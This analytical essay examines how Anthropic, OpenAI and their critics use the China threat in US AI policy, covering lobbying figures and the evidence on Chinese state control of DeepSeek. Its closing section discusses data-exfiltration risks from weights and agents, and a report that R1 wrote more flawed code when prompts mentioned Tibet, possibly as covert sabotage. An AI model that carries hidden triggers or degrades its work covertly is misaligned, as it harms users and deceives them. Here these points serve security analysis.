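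This is why Amodei could say that he did not see DeepSeek's researchers "themselves as adversaries", only as smart, curious people who wanted to make useful technology, and still call them "beholden to an authoritarian government". In his view, their good intentions offer little protection because they may not get to decide how their work is used. To refute this argument, a critic would have to show that the state could not in practice take over a laboratory's models, or would have little use for them. Evidence that DeepSeek is privately owned, or that its founder cares mainly about research, would not be enough.

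Anthropic cites Chinese laws to support its claim that the state can compel companies to cooperate. *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* (Chhabra, 2025) says that laws such as the National Intelligence Law of 2017 and the Cybersecurity Law can force companies to share data and work with the army and the intelligence services. Anthropic sometimes goes further. The 2028 paper says that if a Chinese laboratory had been first to build a model like Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's system for finding software flaws, the party "would have had first access". Officials who can legally demand a model would not necessarily know about it, understand its value and obtain it before anyone else. They might well do so, but that depends on how closely the state watches its laboratories.

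The evidence for the fifth step is strong on repression at home and weaker on China's aims abroad. Anthropic points to Xinjiang, where state security agencies have used facial recognition, biometric data and monitoring of communications against ethnic minorities. This is conduct, which is better evidence of intention than speeches, and a government that has already built such a system would very likely use better tools to extend it. On aims abroad, Amodei warned in January 2026 that China might use powerful AI to "possibly conquer us militarily". China's military plans and its hacking of foreign governments show a wish for greater power abroad, but conquering the United States is a far more extreme aim, and nothing in the essay shows that Beijing has it. Amodei would presumably reply that nobody should wait to find out. That is a reasonable argument for caution when the danger is so large,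 but it doesn't show what Beijing wants.

Anthropic also presents the policy as narrower than it is in practice. In a footnote to the DeepSeek essay, Amodei wrote that the goal was to prevent military dominance, and that China should still enjoy AI's benefits in science and medicine. But the same chips serve both military and civilian purposes. In September 2025 Anthropic went further and barred companies majority-owned by Chinese firms from using Claude anywhere in the world. Chhabra urged the government to consider similar restrictions for the whole industry, and called well-meaning Chinese entrepreneurs and consumers victims of the party's system. None of the texts explains how Chinese hospitals would get the medical benefits Amodei described.

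### What changed between 2025 and 2026

Anthropic's forecast for powerful AI moved back a little and became more tentative. The January 2025 op-ed predicted powerful AI by 2027. In March, Anthropic wrote in a post about its submission that it expected such systems in late 2026 or early 2027. In January 2026, Amodei wrote that they could be one or two years away or considerably further off. At Davos, the editor of The Economist asked whether he stood by his earlier dates. He replied that they would not prove far wrong, that it could take a few years, and that he found it very hard to see it taking longer. In May, the company said it expected "transformative" AI by 2028.

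Anthropic expressed the same urgency in 2025 and 2026. It wrote in April 2025 that the time to strengthen export controls was "now", and in May 2026 that decisions "this year" would determine the future of transformative AI. Both claims could be true if the lead has to be defended every year, but the repetition is a reason to be wary when a company calls any single year decisive.

Anthropic's language about the Chinese Communist Party became harsher during 2025. Its March submission refers to China and to "adversaries" but never mentions the party, and says almost nothing about what Beijing wants. That December, Chhabra told senators that the party does not seek "complementarity or coexistence" with the United States and wants "run-the-table dominance" of the most critical technologies. None of the 19 footnotes in his testimony is attached to that claim. The nearest evidence is an April 2025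 speech in which Xi Jinping told the Politburo to face up to China's gap in AI and seize the initiative. Xi clearly wants China to catch up and perhaps to lead, but most governments with an AI industry want something similar, and that ambition is not a rejection of coexistence.

The description of Chinese laboratories also changed. In January 2025, Amodei used the word "beholden", which suggested people who must answer to a government if it calls on them. The 2028 paper describes the laboratories as "under the jurisdiction and control" of the party and calls the whole sector a "CCP-controlled AI ecosystem". Jurisdiction is easy to establish, since any company in China is subject to Chinese law, but "control" suggests much more, and Anthropic's argument doesn't depend on it.

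In other respects the 2026 paper is more careful than the testimony. Chhabra had called the AI race "ours to lose", but the paper warns that the word "race" wrongly implies a finish line after which one side has won for good. Both the paper and the testimony say that Anthropic objects to authoritarian government, not to the Chinese people.

Chinese safety practice became a larger part of the argument. In March 2025 Anthropic had used R1's answers about biological weapons mainly to argue for government testing. Chhabra then complained that leading Chinese laboratories, unlike most of their American counterparts, do not commonly publish details of how they test for dangerous behaviour. By May 2026 Chinese safety practice had become one of the reasons for wanting an American lead. The paper cites test results to argue that Chinese practice lags behind American practice, and adds that open-weight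 releases let anyone remove whatever safeguards exist. It also says that a close race would push companies on both sides to release models before testing them properly. The paper acknowledges that a growing number of Chinese researchers worry about safety.

The point about a close race is plausible, but a lead makes AI safer only if the leader uses some of it to slow down. In February 2025 Amodei told ChinaTalk roughly how much of a two-year lead he would use for safety work. The 2028 paper says a lead of 12 to 24 months would give democracies "breathing room" to set rules, but it doesn't say how much of that lead American companies should give up.

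The last change is that the 2028 paper explicitly supports dialogue with Chinese experts on AI safety "when possible". It argues that such talks are most likely to succeed when America has a large lead in capability. A country that is far behind may have more to gain from an agreement, but it may also refuse limits that would keep it in second place. The United States and the Soviet Union signed their first treaty limiting strategic weapons in 1972, after the Soviets had roughly caught up. This is only one case, and nuclear missiles are easier to count than AI models, but it suggests that an agreement doesn't always depend on one side being stronger. If Chhabra was right that the party does not want coexistence, it is also unclear what an American lead could persuade the party to accept.

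### The same view of Beijing, a different view of state laws

In the summer of 2025, Congress considered a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. That spring, OpenAI had argued that such laws help China. Anthropic described the Chinese government at least as negatively as OpenAI did, but it opposed the moratorium.

Anthropic explained its position in July, in its response to the AI Action Plan. It shared the administration's concern about a burdensome patchwork of state rules and said it would be best to have a single national standard requiring the leading developers to report publicly on how they test their models and manage catastrophic risks. But it called the moratorium "too blunt an instrument" and said it would keep opposing attempts to stop states from protecting their citizens if the federal government failed to act. It added that voluntary safety policies at Anthropic, OpenAI and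 Google DeepMind had already shown that companies could develop AI responsibly and still innovate.

Anthropic's position is consistent if chips matter most in the contest with China, as Chhabra told the Senate. In that case, publishing a safety report would affect the contest much less than selling China a few hundred thousand processors. On this view, export controls let the US regulate AI at home without losing ground, because they slow China down too. The argument depends on the controls working, however, and a company that doubted they would could share Anthropic's fear of Beijing and still support the moratorium.

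## The critics' argument: the China threat serves the companies that describe it

Critics of the AI industry say that companies can cite China to support almost any request. Samm Sacks, a senior fellow at the think tank New America, calls this an open secret in Washington: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done". The critics also say that the companies describe China's actions inaccurately, and that their warnings may help start the contest they describe.

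### Facebook, antitrust and privacy

US technology companies were citing competition from China to argue against regulation before ChatGPT was released. The AI Now Institute, a research group that favours tighter regulation of large technology companies, had collected examples by early 2023. The best known is from April 2018, when Mark Zuckerberg testified to the Senate after the Cambridge Analytica scandal over Facebook users' data. He said that requiring consent for facial recognition could leave American firms behind Chinese ones. A news photographer also captured his private notes, which included a reply to proposals to split up his company: "break up strengthens Chinese companies". Two years earlier, Zuckerberg had gone for a well-publicised jog around Tiananmen Square, which Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes as a stunt to court the Chinese government.

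Other companies and their lobbyists followed. In 2019 Sheryl Sandberg, then Facebook's chief operating officer, said that people who worried about the size of American technology companies should remember that China would not break up its own. In 2021 a trade group whose members included Amazon, Apple, Google and Facebook published a paper on the national security dangers of several antitrust bills. Twelve former senior security officials then sent a similarly worded letter, and Politico found that all of them had ties to organisations funded by or linked to technology companies. A year later the US Chamber of Commerce used the race with China to argue against a federal privacy bill.

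These warnings presented it as a fact that Chinese technology companies could do as they liked, but Chinese regulators soon acted against some of the country's biggest firms. Beijing fined Alibaba and Tencent for breaking competition rules and passed new data protection laws. Sandberg was right only in the narrow sense that fines are not break-ups. OpenAI made a similar prediction about China in 2025, when it said Chinese developers would have unrestricted use of copyrighted work.

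Fear of China can also support the opposite policy. President Biden said in his 2021 order on competition that the answer to foreign monopolies was more competition at home, not tolerance of American ones. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress set up and former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt led, warned in its final report that concentration in the AI industry threatened American competitiveness. The large companies therefore chose the conclusion about the rivalry that suited them, and officials did not always accept it.

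### *When the Chips are Down*

The fullest version of the critics' case is *When the Chips are Down* (2026), a study by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher on AI risk, with Yi-Ling Liu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim. It traces how, from 2017 onwards, technology companies and investors used the idea of a race with China to win military contracts, export controls and lighter regulation. Liu summarised much of the study in Transformer, a publication on AI policy that Hashim edits. That summary relies mostly on public evidence, such as congressional testimony, advertisements, essays and submissions to the government, along with records of who funded or worked for whom.

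Liu describes two coalitions that drew on the same story. The first, influential under Biden, included Schmidt, the RAND Corporation and Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Its members tended to think that AGI was close and would arrive suddenly, and that whoever got it first would have a lasting advantage. If all of that is right, denying China chips makes sense. The second coalition gained power with Trump and has ties to the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, the data company Scale AI and the investor Peter Thiel. Several of its members doubt that AGI is near. David Sacks, who was Trump's AI adviser, defined winning as a world that runs on American technology, which is a reason to sell more of it abroad and regulate less at home.

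Alexandr Wang, chief executive of the military contractor Scale AI, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much as the United States on AI. His company received a $249 million deal with the Defense Department in 2022, and the department's request for AI money rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. These figures show that a company warning about China gained from military spending on AI, but not whether the warnings caused that spending, since Pentagon officials had their own reasons to worry about China's military.

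Liu is most critical of OpenAI. She notes that its submission on the AI Action Plan mentions China more than 30 times, and that Sam Altman had already cited a Chinese AGI programme in 2017 when asking intelligence officials for money. She also writes that the submission uses China in every policy proposal, which is slightly overstated because the chapter on government adoption is an exception.

Liu places Anthropic's Amodei among the people who pushed the idea of a decisive contest, and she quotes his calls for chip controls. But her examples of companies using China to fight regulation are OpenAI, Andreessen Horowitz and a group that Meta funds, not Anthropic. She also accepts that some people who warn of such a contest believe what they say and have legitimate concerns. Anthropic is the company most likely to fit that description, because it has cited China mainly to ask for trade restrictions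 and has supported some regulation of its own products.

Ó hÉigeartaigh had made a related argument in The Wire China with Kristy Loke, an independent researcher. They wrote that the race to AGI is between American companies, which use the prospect of Chinese AGI to justify it. This explains much of why the companies bring up China in Washington. If OpenAI slowed down, the first company to benefit would probably be Google or Anthropic. A senator has little reason to care which of them wins, but much more reason to care if the winner is Chinese. Still, a company can have American and Chinese rivals at the same time, and DeepSeek's R1 was a serious commercial competitor.

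*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes a harsher critique, which calls the race with China a fiction from the beginning and says that almost nobody outside the West promotes its stronger forms. The claim about the race's origins goes too far. Liu herself dates American fears to 2017, when China's State Council published a plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. American companies didn't invent that plan, though they may have misread or exaggerated it.

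The companies also had a receptive audience. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), which argues that talk of an arms race has weakened domestic regulation, cites a Senate hearing in May 2025 at which the Republican Ted Cruz and the Democrat Maria Cantwell both spoke of beating China. Altman, who was testifying, asked for "sensible regulation that does not slow us down". When both parties already think this way, lobbyists will mention China whatever they believe. How often a company mentions China is therefore better evidence of what works in Washington than of what the company thinks.

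### Is there anything to win?

The law professors Yonathan Arbel and Matthew Tokson (2026) argue in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, an essay for the national-security law site Lawfare, that a race needs a finish line and AI has none. The country that is ahead this year has to defend its position next year. It could make a military lead permanent only by conquering or disabling its rival, which few people who talk of winning would openly propose.

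They also argue that going faster may not increase the lead. When OpenAI released o1, its first model to reason at length before answering, it kept its methods secret. But the release showed competitors that the approach worked, and DeepSeek published R1 four months later. Companies also learn from each other's papers, hire each other's staff and copy each other's models. If American progress speeds up Chinese progress in these ways, removing safety rules to help American companies move faster gains the country less than it appears to, while the risks from hasty development remain. Arbel and Tokson say the race can also give a laboratory a "convenient alibi" for neglecting safety.

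This is a strong reply to OpenAI's claim that losing access to copyrighted data would leave the race "effectively over". It is weaker against Anthropic, whose policy relies on the kind of lead that depends on factories, capital and manufacturing skill, which cannot be downloaded. Arbel and Tokson concede that some technologies do not leak quickly, including extreme ultraviolet lithography, the process used to make the most advanced chips, where leads have lasted for decades for this reason.

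The remaining disagreement is about AI that improves AI. Anthropic expects this to help the leader stay ahead. Arbel and Tokson reply that a lasting lead would require exponential gains, whereas returns in technology usually diminish, and that electricity and hardware would eventually limit progress. China has plenty of electricity. Past arms races can't settle the disagreement, because no earlier weapon helped to design its successor.

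### How talk of a race could start one

Critics also argue that the story could become true because people act on it. Arbel and Tokson call this a "security dilemma", a term from international relations. One country takes steps that it regards as defensive, its rival sees a threat and responds in kind, and the first country takes the response as proof that it was right to worry. On this account, American companies persuade Washington that it is in a race, Washington invests and restricts exports to win it, and Beijing decides that it must race too. The companies can then cite China's efforts as confirmation.

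Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, apply this to superintelligence. They judge that China does not yet seem determined to race to build it, and they want the United States to avoid provoking China into doing so. American signals have been explicit. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. In August 2026 Zuckerberg was still writing of the need to "accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals".

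Some people with industry experience share the concern. Verity Harding, DeepMind's first global head of policy, now directs a Cambridge University project on AI and geopolitics. Contributors to the project's essay collection warned that whether the arms race framing is accurate matters less than the fact that it could become self-fulfilling, according to Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging*.

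There is little direct evidence that this is happening in Beijing. The most concrete example comes from Sacks of New America, who was at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025 when the White House published its AI Action Plan. A Chinese participant at one meeting said that the plan's opening line, about a race for global dominance, made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. The remark is plausible and describes a real problem, since a Chinese official who wants to move faster can now quote the White House. But it is a single remark, which Sacks passed on to Liu, and it doesn't show that Chinese policy changed.

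The companies' share of the blame is also uncertain. The Trump administration had made American dominance its goal before it asked the companies for comments, and Beijing probably pays more attention to what Washington does than to what OpenAI writes. A ban on selling advanced chips to China harms Chinese companies whether or not anyone calls it part of a race. If the self-fulfilling argument is right, it counts more heavily against Anthropic, which has campaigned for such bans, than against companies that mostly used China to ask for favours at home. Anthropic would answer that a government already determined to acquire the technology needs no provocation. Researchers could test the two views by looking for Chinese plans that changed after particular American actions, and for officials who gave those actions as the reason.

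If Beijing was not racing in 2025 but American policy later persuades it to start, the companies were wrong when they spoke, even though they will look right afterwards. China's later behaviour therefore can't simply be treated as evidence of its earlier intentions.

### What the companies spend in Washington

The sums that AI developers spend on federal lobbying have risen quickly from a low base. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington*, gives these figures for the second quarter of 2026:

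| Company | Federal lobbying, April to June 2026 | Change from the previous quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $1.97 million | up 26% |
| Nvidia | $1.25 million | not given |
| OpenAI | $1.2 million | up almost 18% |

Anthropic spent $3.53 million on lobbying in the first half of 2026 and OpenAI spent $2.22 million, according to Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, a Norwegian summary of a Financial Times report. Anthropic's spending had more than doubled in a year, and OpenAI's had nearly doubled. Google spent around $6.5 million. Spending by major AI companies jumped again in the third quarter, as the industry faced criticism from both parties and the prospect of more regulation, according to POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026). Gold (2026) reported in *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* that Meta spent $5.9 million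 in those three months, more than any other large technology company.

These totals leave out the companies' and investors' far larger spending on elections through super PACs. They also cover every subject a company lobbies on. OpenAI and Anthropic told Congress that theirs included cybersecurity, copyright, cloud computing and defence procurement, so the totals don't show how much went on arguments about China. The growth in spending does show that OpenAI and Anthropic think Washington's decisions are worth more effort. Anthropic and Nvidia spend similar amounts to push chip policy in opposite directions, so the totals can't show which company is right.

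### From self-interest to falsehood

A company's commercial interest in warning about China affects how much weight its word deserves, but it doesn't make the warning false. If a company would be just as likely to say that China is racing for AGI whether or not it were true, then its saying so should neither raise nor lower anyone's estimate that it is true. That estimate should stay where the independent evidence had put it.

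For this reason, the self-interest argument weakens some statements much more than others. OpenAI gave no source for its claim about the party's 2030 goal, so readers have to trust the company, and the argument gives them reason not to. Anthropic cites a Chinese law that obliges companies to help the intelligence services, and because anyone can read that law, Anthropic's motives for citing it hardly matter.

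One clue to whether a company believes what it says is whether the argument or the request came first. Facebook does badly on this test, since Zuckerberg was courting Beijing until American regulators became a threat. OpenAI's record is mixed. It used R1 as a new reason for old requests, but it has talked of a Chinese rival for about as long as it has had its ambitions. Anthropic was founded in 2021, and its public campaign for chip controls began after the government had imposed them. Chhabra, who now makes the case for Anthropic, was one of the people WIRED credited with laying the groundwork for those controls before he worked there. He evidently didn't adopt his views to suit his employer, though Anthropic may well have hired him because of them.

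The order of events is only a clue, because people can find a good new reason for something they have long wanted. Companies facing the same rival also ask for opposite things, which is stronger evidence. Nvidia sells chips and says America wins by sharing its technology with the world. A trade group that represents Amazon, Meta and Microsoft has also opposed stricter controls. Anthropic buys chips, competes with Chinese developers and wants the controls tightened. Each position fits the company's business, as the critics would expect, and the disagreement shows that fear of China doesn't by itself lead to any particular policy.

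Commercial interest does not explain everything, though. OpenAI and Anthropic sell similar products to similar customers and face the same competition from cheap Chinese models. Yet in 2025 OpenAI argued that state AI laws helped China, and Anthropic opposed the moratorium on them. Anthropic's position may be partly self-interested, since regulation could suit a company that markets itself as careful. But if critics can attribute both support for regulation and opposition to it to self-interest, then self-interest does little to explain why the two companies disagreed.

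### Anthropic's cutoff of Chinese-owned customers

The best evidence that a company is sincere is that it takes positions that cost it money. Amodei's public attack on chip sales to China is some evidence of this kind, because it offended Nvidia, which planned to invest in his company, Anthropic. Anthropic's support for the controls themselves is not, because they hold back its competitors and may leave more chips for American buyers.

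Anthropic's decision in September 2025 to bar Chinese-owned companies from Claude, wherever they operate, is a better test. Anthropic turned away paying customers whom its American rivals remained free to serve. It would have had little reason to do this first if it used China only as a talking point.

Anthropic may also have self-interested reasons for the ban. It has accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese laboratories of copying its models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, so keeping Chinese companies out also protects its product. Publicly giving up customers makes its advice on export controls more persuasive in Washington. And if the government extended the restriction to the whole industry, as Chhabra has urged, Anthropic's rivals would lose the same customers. The concern about copying doesn't fully explain the ban, however, because people who open fraudulent accounts are already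 breaking the rules, and a ban that covers a Chinese-owned shipping firm in Singapore goes well beyond what is needed to stop an AI laboratory in Hangzhou from copying Claude.

On balance, the cutoff is good evidence that Anthropic's leaders believe what they say about the Chinese government, but not that they are right, because people often make sacrifices for mistaken beliefs. It is also not evidence about OpenAI, whose China-related requests in March 2025 would all have helped its business or done it little harm.

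### The critics' own interests

The critics also have interests and commitments. AI Now campaigns for stronger regulation of technology companies, so it has a reason to play down an argument against regulation. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke want more cooperation with China on AI risks. Liu quotes an executive of Concordia AI, a Beijing safety consultancy whose work would benefit from such cooperation.

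Transformer's funding is more surprising. Liu's article discloses that the publication's main funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which also funds the centre where she is a resident journalist. Under its old name, the foundation paid for work at RAND and the Georgetown centre, two of the institutions she says shaped the case for containing China. It also once gave OpenAI $30 million, and its founding chief executive joined Anthropic in 2025. If funding decided conclusions, we would expect Liu to have criticised all of them less.

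## Whether the Chinese state controls DeepSeek and other Chinese labs

In March 2025, OpenAI called DeepSeek "state-controlled" without giving a source. Whether that was fair depends on what kind of control OpenAI meant. Chinese law gives the state wide powers over every company in China. But DeepSeek had no known state shareholder at the time, and nobody has published evidence that officials run its research.

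### Ownership

Liang Wenfeng launched DeepSeek in 2023 with money from his hedge fund, High-Flyer, according to Griessel (2026), in *Who Owns DeepSeek, The Chinese AI Company?* But a month after OpenAI's submission, the House Select Committee on China announced the results of a bipartisan investigation. *Moolenaar, Krishnamoorthi Unveil Explosive Report on Chinese AI Firm DeepSeek* (2025) said that a "CCP-linked company" led by "Lian Wenfang" owned and operated DeepSeek. The announcement misspells the founder's name and does not explain the link, which could be anything from a shareholding to a meeting with officials.

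DeepSeek first took outside money in June 2026. It raised around 50 billion yuan at a valuation of about 400 billion yuan ($59.2 billion), according to *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry* (Jiang, 2026). Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, put in about 20 billion yuan himself, and the state chip fund that had been rumored to lead the round did not lead it. Most other investors had to invest through entities that Liang held, give up their voting rights and keep their shares for five years unless the company listed sooner, according to *刚刚，梁文锋千亿融资细节曝光* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese-language summary of reporting by The Information.

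Among the investors, only the state's national AI fund was exempt from these terms. It invested 1 billion yuan, which bought about 0.25% of the company at that valuation. A stake that small carries little voting power unless it comes with special rights, as sometimes happens in China. In 2021, for example, a state-backed firm took a 1% stake in the main Chinese subsidiary of ByteDance, TikTok's owner, and received one of its three board seats.

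State investors supplied about 27% of the money in DeepSeek's second funding round, in October 2026, up from 2% in the first. They included China Mobile, China Telecom and China Life, though Tencent and the battery maker CATL invested the most. The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding* described the backers as leading Chinese technology investors and some of the country's most powerful state-backed institutions.

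That 27% is a share of the second funding round, not of DeepSeek as a whole. Company registration records show that the vehicle for the round holds 17.3% of DeepSeek, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser*. State investors therefore bought about 4.7% of the company (27% of 17.3%), and the national fund's earlier stake brings the total to roughly 5%. This estimate leaves out any state money inside the private funds that invested, and DeepSeek has not disclosed what rights the new shareholders received.

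Even the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) called DeepSeek "a foreign, privately-owned company" when it ordered civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's products. The order, which Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026) quotes at length, is dated 24 July 2026, before the second round closed.

Neither Alibaba nor Moonshot, the Beijing company behind the Kimi models, is a state-owned enterprise. Alibaba is listed in New York and Hong Kong and has been a large investor in Moonshot.

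### Subsidy

OpenAI also called DeepSeek "state-subsidized", but named no grant, loan or tax break. Others have used the same description, including Huot-Marchand (2025) in *US House Select Committee Report Accuses DeepSeek of Spying*. DeepSeek may well have received ordinary tax relief, because China taxes qualifying technology companies at a reduced rate. Many governments offer similar relief, so it would be weak evidence that the state controls the company.

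The state's investments in 2026 are not clearly subsidies either. A government subsidises a company when it offers it better terms than a private investor would. State institutions invested in DeepSeek alongside Tencent and CATL, and demand was so strong that DeepSeek doubled its target. The title *How Beijing became China's biggest tech venture capitalist, from AI to chips* (Chen 2026) also suggests that state money is common across Chinese technology, so its presence doesn't set DeepSeek apart.

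DeepSeek's costs are weak evidence against heavy state support. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported that DeepSeek raised more money than planned partly because servers became more expensive. During the four months of fundraising, it said, the price of a server with eight Nvidia B300 chips rose from about 15 million to 19 million yuan, which is more than five times the price in most countries. DeepSeek would have had less reason to worry about that price if the state were giving it ample computing power.

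### Legal compulsion

The strongest evidence for state control is in Chinese law. Article 7 of the National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations and citizens to support, assist and cooperate with national intelligence work in accordance with the law. Article 14 lets the intelligence agencies request that help. The Cybersecurity Law requires network operators to give technical support to the police and state security agencies when those agencies are protecting national security or investigating crimes. The Data Security Law of 2021 requires companies to cooperate when the same agencies need data for those purposes.

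The Intelligence Law doesn't define intelligence work precisely or make clear how far the duty to cooperate extends. Its wording easily covers handing over a customer's messages. Secretly altering a product before its release is a much bigger demand, which the law neither mentions nor rules out. Article 8 requires intelligence agencies to respect the lawful rights of people and organisations, and defenders of the law stress that cooperation must be lawful.

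In practice, the wording of Chinese law may matter less than companies' inability to resist it. American law can also compel companies to hand over foreigners' communications, but American companies have challenged such demands in court and publish figures on how many they receive. Chinese companies have no independent court to turn to. OpenAI's warning that the party could compel DeepSeek to hand over data was therefore sound, and its warning about tampering was a reasonable inference.

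Anthropic claims that the Chinese Communist Party "would have had first access" to a Chinese equivalent of Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that is also very good at finding software flaws. Chinese rules from 2021 would give officials early knowledge of some flaws that such a model found, but they don't require a lab to hand over the model. A company must report a security flaw in its own network product to the industry ministry within two days of finding it. The rules only encourage it to report flaws in other companies' products to the government. It may not give details of an unpublished flaw to foreigners, other than the product's maker.

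All these laws apply equally to Moonshot, Alibaba and the Chinese subsidiaries of American companies. They show what the state may demand of DeepSeek, but not that it has made any particular demand. The House Select Committee on China alleged that DeepSeek "covertly funnels" American user data to the Chinese Communist Party, but the finding listed under that allegation is only that the data travels over unsecured networks to China and is valuable to the party as intelligence. The party could obtain data stored in China, but that doesn't establish that anyone has collected it.

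### Party influence

The party's influence is clearest in what Chinese models will discuss. Chinese rules from 2023 require AI services offered to the public in China to uphold "core socialist values". Every major Chinese lab, whatever its founder believes, therefore trains or filters its models to avoid certain subjects.

The House committee said that DeepSeek manipulates more than 85% of its responses to suppress content on democracy, Taiwan, Hong Kong and human rights. The figure presumably refers to answers to questions on those subjects, which is believable. It cannot refer to all responses, because most people ask a chatbot about other things. The committee also called DeepSeek "ideologically aligned with Xi Jinping Thought", but gave no evidence for this in its announcement. The law firm Mintz (2025) observed that the title of the committee's report, which calls DeepSeek the Chinese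 Communist Party's "Latest Tool for Spying", reveals the report's point of view.

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, attended a meeting with China's premier in January 2025 and another with Xi Jinping in February, where Alibaba's founder, Jack Ma, was also present. Chinese company law also requires firms to accommodate party organisations. The party therefore has ways to make its wishes known to all three companies, but these facts don't show how often it uses them or whether the companies change their plans as a result.

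### Direction

If the state directed DeepSeek day to day, officials would choose what it builds, when it releases a model or who may use it. Public information about its research plans suggests that Liang sets them. According to one of Jiang's sources, he told investors in May 2026 that DeepSeek wanted to do anything that would make its models more intelligent and had no interest in anything else.

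Since the start of 2026, the Chinese state has limited foreign travel by leading AI specialists at private companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, according to Bloomberg's sources. InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни* (2026) relays their account in Ukrainian. By September, the spouses and children of some executives also needed Beijing's permission to travel abroad, even for a short trip. Press reports of travel limits at DeepSeek go back to March 2025, around the time of OpenAI's submission. Beijing also forced Meta to undo its $2 billion purchase of Manus, an AI company founded in China.

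Beijing can keep an engineer in the country or cancel a sale, which gives it far more control over its AI companies than Washington usually has over American ones. But these are powers to block actions, and Beijing may still let the companies choose their own research. Those powers may soon grow. *DeepSeek fires back at U.S. federal agency ban* (Chan, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Beijing proposed limits on the export of certain advanced AI models. If the limits cover open-weight models, officials could decide whether DeepSeek may publish its next one.

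In September, China's internet regulator was investigating whether DeepSeek and Moonshot had passed users' prompts to Anthropic's Claude, according to InternetUA, which cited Gizmodo. The investigation is evidence against the idea that the state directs everything the labs do. But it also shows that officials watch the labs, which supports Anthropic's argument that the state would notice a powerful model and take it.

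### Claims about military use

American officials have said that DeepSeek works for China's military. The House Select Committee on China said in its newsletter, *The Select* (April 2025), that DeepSeek's tools had helped military research institutes write code, work in foreign languages and develop models with possible uses in cyber warfare and surveillance. The institutes could have done this without the company's involvement, because anyone can download its models. Chinese military researchers had used Meta's Llama in the same way.

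In June 2025, an unnamed senior State Department official made a stronger allegation, telling Reuters that DeepSeek had willingly supported China's military and intelligence operations. The official said this support went beyond making its models freely available, and pointed to more than 150 mentions of DeepSeek in procurement records of the Chinese army and its suppliers. A mention may only mean that a buyer wanted DeepSeek's free model installed, so the count is weak evidence of willing help. The US government may have better evidence that it hasn't published.

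A year later an interagency panel approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms to the Entity List, which restricts American exports to listed companies. The administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing, according to *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026). The panel's vote suggests that several agencies took the security case seriously, but it did not reveal their evidence.

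In November 2025 the Financial Times reported on a White House memo alleging that Alibaba helped the Chinese military with operations against American targets. Alibaba denied the allegation.

Even if all these allegations are true, working for the military is different from being under its direction. OpenAI and Anthropic each won a contract worth up to $200 million from the US Defense Department in 2025.

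### "State-controlled" in 2025 and in 2026

| Meaning of control | Public evidence about DeepSeek in March 2025 | Public evidence by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership | No known state stake | State investors hold roughly 5%, and Liang remains in charge |
| Subsidy | OpenAI named none | State investment alongside private money, with no sign of easier terms |
| Legal compulsion | Strong | Strong |
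| Party influence | Censorship rules that bind all Chinese AI services, and Liang's meetings with leaders | The same rules |
| Direction | Early press reports of travel limits | Wider travel limits, but no published evidence of orders about research |

The evidence available in March 2025 supported calling DeepSeek "subject to state compulsion" and, more loosely, "subject to party influence". It did not support calling DeepSeek "state-controlled" in the sense most readers would understand, that the state owned or ran it. Officials may have told OpenAI things it could not cite. In January the White House confirmed that the National Security Council was reviewing DeepSeek's model, but it released no findings, according to Inside Global Tech's *U.S. Federal and State Governments Moving Quickly to Restrict Use of DeepSeek* (2025).

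The claim that the state controls DeepSeek is somewhat closer to the truth now that the state owns shares in the company and has more control over its staff. But the state's stake is only 5%, and DeepSeek's founder kept the voting rights from the first funding round, so this still falls well short of control of the company. The same conclusion applies to Moonshot and Alibaba, because the state has the same legal powers over them and the public evidence that it directs them is no stronger.

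### The app and the downloaded model

The Chinese state's power over DeepSeek matters more to some American customers than to others, depending on how they use the company's models. Suppose an engineering firm in Ohio wants to use DeepSeek to summarise contracts and write code. It could give its staff the DeepSeek app, or download an open-weight model and run it on its own servers.

Using DeepSeek's app puts data at risk even if the company has no bad intentions. Every contract an employee pastes in goes to DeepSeek's servers in China, where the intelligence and data laws apply. According to the DHS order, the service also collects personal details when people open accounts, may track their devices, and could pass sensitive data to China. The order also cites a security firm's finding of critical flaws in the iPhone app.

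If the firm runs the downloaded model, the contracts stay in Ohio. Model weights are a large file of numbers. They can't send data to Beijing unless the software running them opens a connection, and the firm controls that software. Some older file formats for weights can hide a program that runs when someone loads the file, but safer formats store only the numbers. The firm would need to be more careful if it let the model act as an agent with access to email or the web, because the model could then send data out by itself. Blocking outgoing traffic would prevent most of that.

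Downloading the model removes only part of the censorship. The app can delete or replace an answer after the model has written it, but that filter is not part of the download. Refusals and slanted answers that came from training are in the weights. A firm that downloads the model can retrain it to reduce them, as the American company Perplexity did with R1 in February 2025. Political training can also affect work that has nothing to do with politics, such as writing code. The American security company CrowdStrike reported in November 2025 that R1 wrote code with serious flaws 19% of the time in ordinary tests, and 27% of the time when the prompt said the code was for an industrial system in Tibet. CrowdStrike thought the increase was more likely a side effect of training than deliberate sabotage.

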